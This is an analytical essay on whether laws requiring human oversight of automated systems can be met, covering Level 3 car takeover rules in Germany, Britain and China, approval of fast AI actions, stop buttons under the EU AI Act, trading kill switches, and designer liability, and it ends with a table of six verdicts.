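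Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), in the version amended in May 2026, lets drivers of Level 3 cars turn away from the traffic if they remain alert enough to take over. When the car requests it, they must take over *unverzüglich*, which in German law generally means without culpable delay. A driver who responds as quickly as they reasonably can has therefore complied with this rule, even if the car still crashes. The car must give notice with a sufficient reserve of time. The Act gives no number of seconds for either duty.

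Britain has also not yet set a minimum time for taking back control. Section 7 of its Automated Vehicles Act, *Transition demands* (2024), requires the government to set rules that make the period "long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare to assume, and assume, control". The government says the user-in-charge, who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself, must be awake but need not watch the road. It has asked the public what the minimum period should be. Section 7 is not yet in force, and the government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

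The same Act protects people from blame for failures they could not prevent. Under its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car issues a proper request to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the car then fails to deal safely with a driver who has not responded. The immunity still applies after the driver takes over if the car had already created a situation that careful and competent driving could not rescue.

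From July 2027, China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to Lin (蔺, 2026) in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* reports that the standard also covers Level 4 cars but not automated parking. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the draft required a car to move out of traffic and stop if the driver did not respond.

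Monitoring will help most with drivers who are plainly unable to respond. A camera can detect closed eyes, but it is much harder to tell whether a driver reading a book will need 3 seconds or 9 to take over.

Evidence from customers may take longer to arrive than the new rules suggest. *Autonomes Fahren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a research paper for the German parliament, reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval to sell Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

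### Taking over with no warning

German drivers must sometimes take over from a Level 3 car that has not issued a request. Section 1b requires this if they realise, or ought to realise "auf Grund offensichtlicher Umstände" (because of obvious circumstances), that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold. The law allows drivers to read while the automation is on. A driver reading a book would notice a burst tyre or smoke from the bonnet, but taking over would be hard because the driver must work out what is wrong with no explanation from the car. The same driver would not notice that the lane markings had disappeared, so could not fulfil the duty in that case.

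The word "obvious" probably means that the German rule doesn't require the impossible, but courts must still decide what should have been obvious to someone who was allowed to look away. This problem is less likely to arise under the British rules, because a user-in-charge normally keeps the immunity until the time to respond to a request has ended.

At Level 2, the driver has to deal with hazards that the car has missed. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to keep the system's actions controllable, taking into account "the driver's potential reaction time", but it sets no minimum. One of the methods it lists is to limit how strongly the system can steer. Suppose a fault makes a car steer towards the next lane from a position 0.8 metres inside the line. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, it will reach the line after

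t = √(2 × 0.8 / a).

The driver has 1.3 seconds to stop the drift before the car reaches the line if the sideways acceleration is 1 m/s², and 2.5 seconds if it is 0.25 m/s². Alert test drivers in California took 1.14 seconds on average to resume control, so many of them would be too late to correct the stronger drift, but most could probably correct the weaker one. Cutting the sideways acceleration to a quarter nearly doubles the time available, which helps the driver more than any training would.

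Avoiding an obstacle in about three seconds is hard for a driver watching the road, since more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers failed to do it. Avoiding one in less than a second is practically impossible, because even an alert driver would not have time to complete the manoeuvre.

The UN regulations require the car to handle many of these emergencies. A Level 2 car must have automatic emergency braking, and its driving assistance must not switch that braking off. Regulation 157 goes further and requires a Level 3 car to respond to an imminent collision itself, much as Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants.

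### Approving every action of a fast system

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance and safety, describes a proposed California law, SB 833, that would require "human approval before AI executes actions in critical infrastructure". Because the system has to wait for approval, the person can take as long as they need over each action, but the people who rely on the system may not be able to wait that long.

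Suppose an AI system balances a power grid by making an adjustment every 4 seconds, or 900 an hour. If each takes 36 seconds to check, the operator needs nine reviewers working without a break to keep up. Even then, every adjustment would rest on readings at least 36 seconds old by the time it was approved, and nine more would have come due in the meantime. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten this delay.

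Reviewers therefore cannot check every action before approving it if the system has to keep working at machine speed. They could keep up only by approving actions without checking them, as Cigna's doctors did. That might satisfy a rule that required only a person's approval, but it would not protect anyone.

The duty becomes feasible when a person has few actions to approve and the system can wait safely. Germany's rules for driverless cars work this way. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must first stop safely. It then sends a remote supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves it only if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor proposes a different manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry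 it out.

The stopped car may still block a road while it waits, and one storm could leave dozens of cars needing help at once. But a delay does far less harm here than on the power grid, and the supervisor does not have to watch every car continuously.

Anthropic's test of permission requests showed that having enough time does not ensure good judgement. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a more encouraging study of over 32,000 scans, in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. They caught hundreds of blood clots that the tool had missed.

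The radiologists overrode the tool about 640 times, and most of those overrides were correct, which is a strong reason to keep the radiologists. But to judge how well they supervised the tool, we would need to know how many of its errors they accepted, and the overrides don't show that. The radiologists were also experts looking at the scans themselves, so their success may not carry over to someone approving unfamiliar commands.

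### Stopping a system on demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them intervene or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Article 14 sets no time limit for intervening or halting the system, because high-risk systems range from hiring software to medical devices.

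Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all of the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding it is serious enough to stop the system. A supervisor can fulfil a duty to stop the system when told to, provided the button works and the system is safe once stopped. Stopping it before it does any harm is feasible only if the harm builds up slowly enough for a person to react, which is impossible in a 25-millisecond price crash.

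EU rules on trading algorithms deal with part of this delay. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight Capital's average rate, about $12 million of unwanted positions would have built up in those five seconds, and about $160 million if someone had then taken another minute to decide. Both sums are large, but far below the $6.65 billion that had built up after 45 minutes.

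However, a kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so a firm still has to deal with the shares it has already bought or sold.

Under Germany's law on driverless cars, the remote supervisor must deactivate the automation without delay when the car signals that this is necessary, and the car must give the signal in good time. Passengers can also deactivate it. In either case the car stops in the safest place it can, with its hazard lights on, and it does the same if it loses its radio link. Responding to a signal is easier for the supervisor than watching for problems, but the design depends on the car recognising that something is wrong.

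### Setting limits beforehand and reviewing afterwards

A person who sets limits on a system before it runs can take days to decide. In Germany, driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, and must stop themselves when they reach the boundary. The Road Traffic Act also requires the cars' owners to store data when a supervisor intervenes, when there is an accident or near-accident, and when a car swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly. The authorities can request this data to check that the cars and their approved areas are still safe.

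The EU's trading rules require limits that work at machine speed. Firms must cap the value of each order and the number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy before the system switches it off. Only a designated staff member can switch it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Knight's faulty program within seconds.

People can set limits and review results, but this will not prevent all harm. They can set limits only on things they have thought of, and a limit that is too loose prevents little harm.

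Recording operators helps only if someone reviews the recordings, as Uber's failure to watch its own showed. Reviewing a small sample every week is better than keeping a complete archive that nobody opens. Near-accidents are particularly useful to review because they show supervisors succeeding as well as failing, while crash files show only failures.

Htin proposes that companies report serious AI failures and near misses to a central database, as drug companies report side effects. This would help firms set limits against failures that other firms have already had. But companies may hide their failures in internal records or behind confidentiality agreements, so a voluntary database would probably miss many of the most embarrassing ones.

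### Whether oversight laws demand the impossible

Htin argues that lawmakers require a person to be present without making sure that the person can do the job. He writes that regulators who require a task that people cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". The operator then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that began with the design.

He supports this with cases in which people trusted a machine for too long. In a 2016 experiment, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though they had seen it malfunction and a safe route was marked. In the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned, and could not recover once the autopilot disengaged.

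Ben Green made a related argument in 2022 about policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on human oversight that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it was appropriate and that the proposed oversight would work.

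The evidence supports much of this case, most strongly where the law requires checks at a pace that leaves no time for judgement, or puts a person in charge of a system that can detect what people can't. Htin gives the example of a hospital that asks a doctor to verify an AI tool's findings when the tool relies on image patterns that no human can see. The doctor can check whether a finding fits the patient's other symptoms, but cannot check the pattern itself.

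Unreliable performance is not automatically a breach of duty, because a court can still ask whether a particular person took reasonable care. Htin treats the Uber operator's streaming of a television show as an example of the vigilance decrement. That goes too far, because the decrement affects people who are trying to pay attention.

His own legal test gives a better argument for moving responsibility to designers. The Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, treats a person or company as negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

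B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a factory machine has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million accident, so P × L is $50,000. If a sensor costing $10,000 a year would prevent the accident, the factory is negligent not to fit one. If the only alternative is for an operator to watch the machine for eight hours without a lapse, no amount of effort will achieve it, and the formula gives no reason to blame the operator for failing. The same accident can therefore be the designer's fault without being the operator's.

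Htin would keep human oversight but attach duties to it. Companies that use AI would have to design the supervisor's job around human abilities and train people on how the system fails. A judge, for instance, might have to write down an initial view before seeing a computer's risk score. Developers would have to show that they had followed recognised safety standards, and courts would presume negligence if they could not.

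Defenders of the current laws can answer that many of these laws already bind designers. Article 14 mainly covers how companies must build high-risk systems, which includes helping overseers guard against relying on them too much. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop itself if the driver fails to take over. The World Economic Forum reports that Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require a reviewer with the competence and authority to overrule the machine, and that Vietnam bans companies from disabling the means by which people oversee and control AI.

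This reply works well for cars, because the UN regulations set times and braking rates that engineers can test, and they require a fallback for when the driver does not respond. The reply is weaker for AI systems in general, because a requirement for "effective" oversight has little effect until someone decides how to measure it. A company can appoint a trained person and give them a stop button without knowing how many errors they catch.

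Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for test results. Before a company relies on human reviewers, it could plant errors in their normal workload, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. It could then report the share of errors the reviewers catch, how long they take and how both change over a shift. This test would not work for faults that are too dangerous or too unfamiliar to plant.

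### The six verdicts

The verdicts apply to a trained person who is fit to do the job. "Required response" distinguishes rules that require attention or readiness from rules that require a particular action.

| Duty | Required response | Time available | Verdict | Design that makes it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch without a lapse | Continuous attention | No window stated; first warning after 5 s of looking away | Impossible to fulfil every time; hard even with some lapses allowed | Automatic braking, so that a lapse is less likely to cause a crash |
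| Take over on request | Readiness, then prompt action | Usually at least 10 s before the car starts to stop itself | Feasible for most drivers; impossible to fulfil every time | Earlier requests and a car that can stop safely |
| Take over without warning | Immediate action when the need is apparent | Often 3 s or less | Hard with about 3 s; impossible under 1 s or if the driver has no cue | Weaker steering faults and automatic emergency manoeuvres |
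| Approve every action of a fast system | A decision on each action | As long as the system can wait | Impossible at machine speed; feasible for a few actions | A safe waiting state and approval only for exceptional actions |
| Stop a system on demand | Ability to halt it, then action when needed | Milliseconds to hours | Feasible after a clear prompt; impossible if harm takes milliseconds | Automatic triggers, rate limits and a safe stopped state |
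| Set limits and review results | Decisions before and after operation | Hours to months | Feasible, but impossible to foresee every failure | Limits that a machine enforces, and regular sampling |
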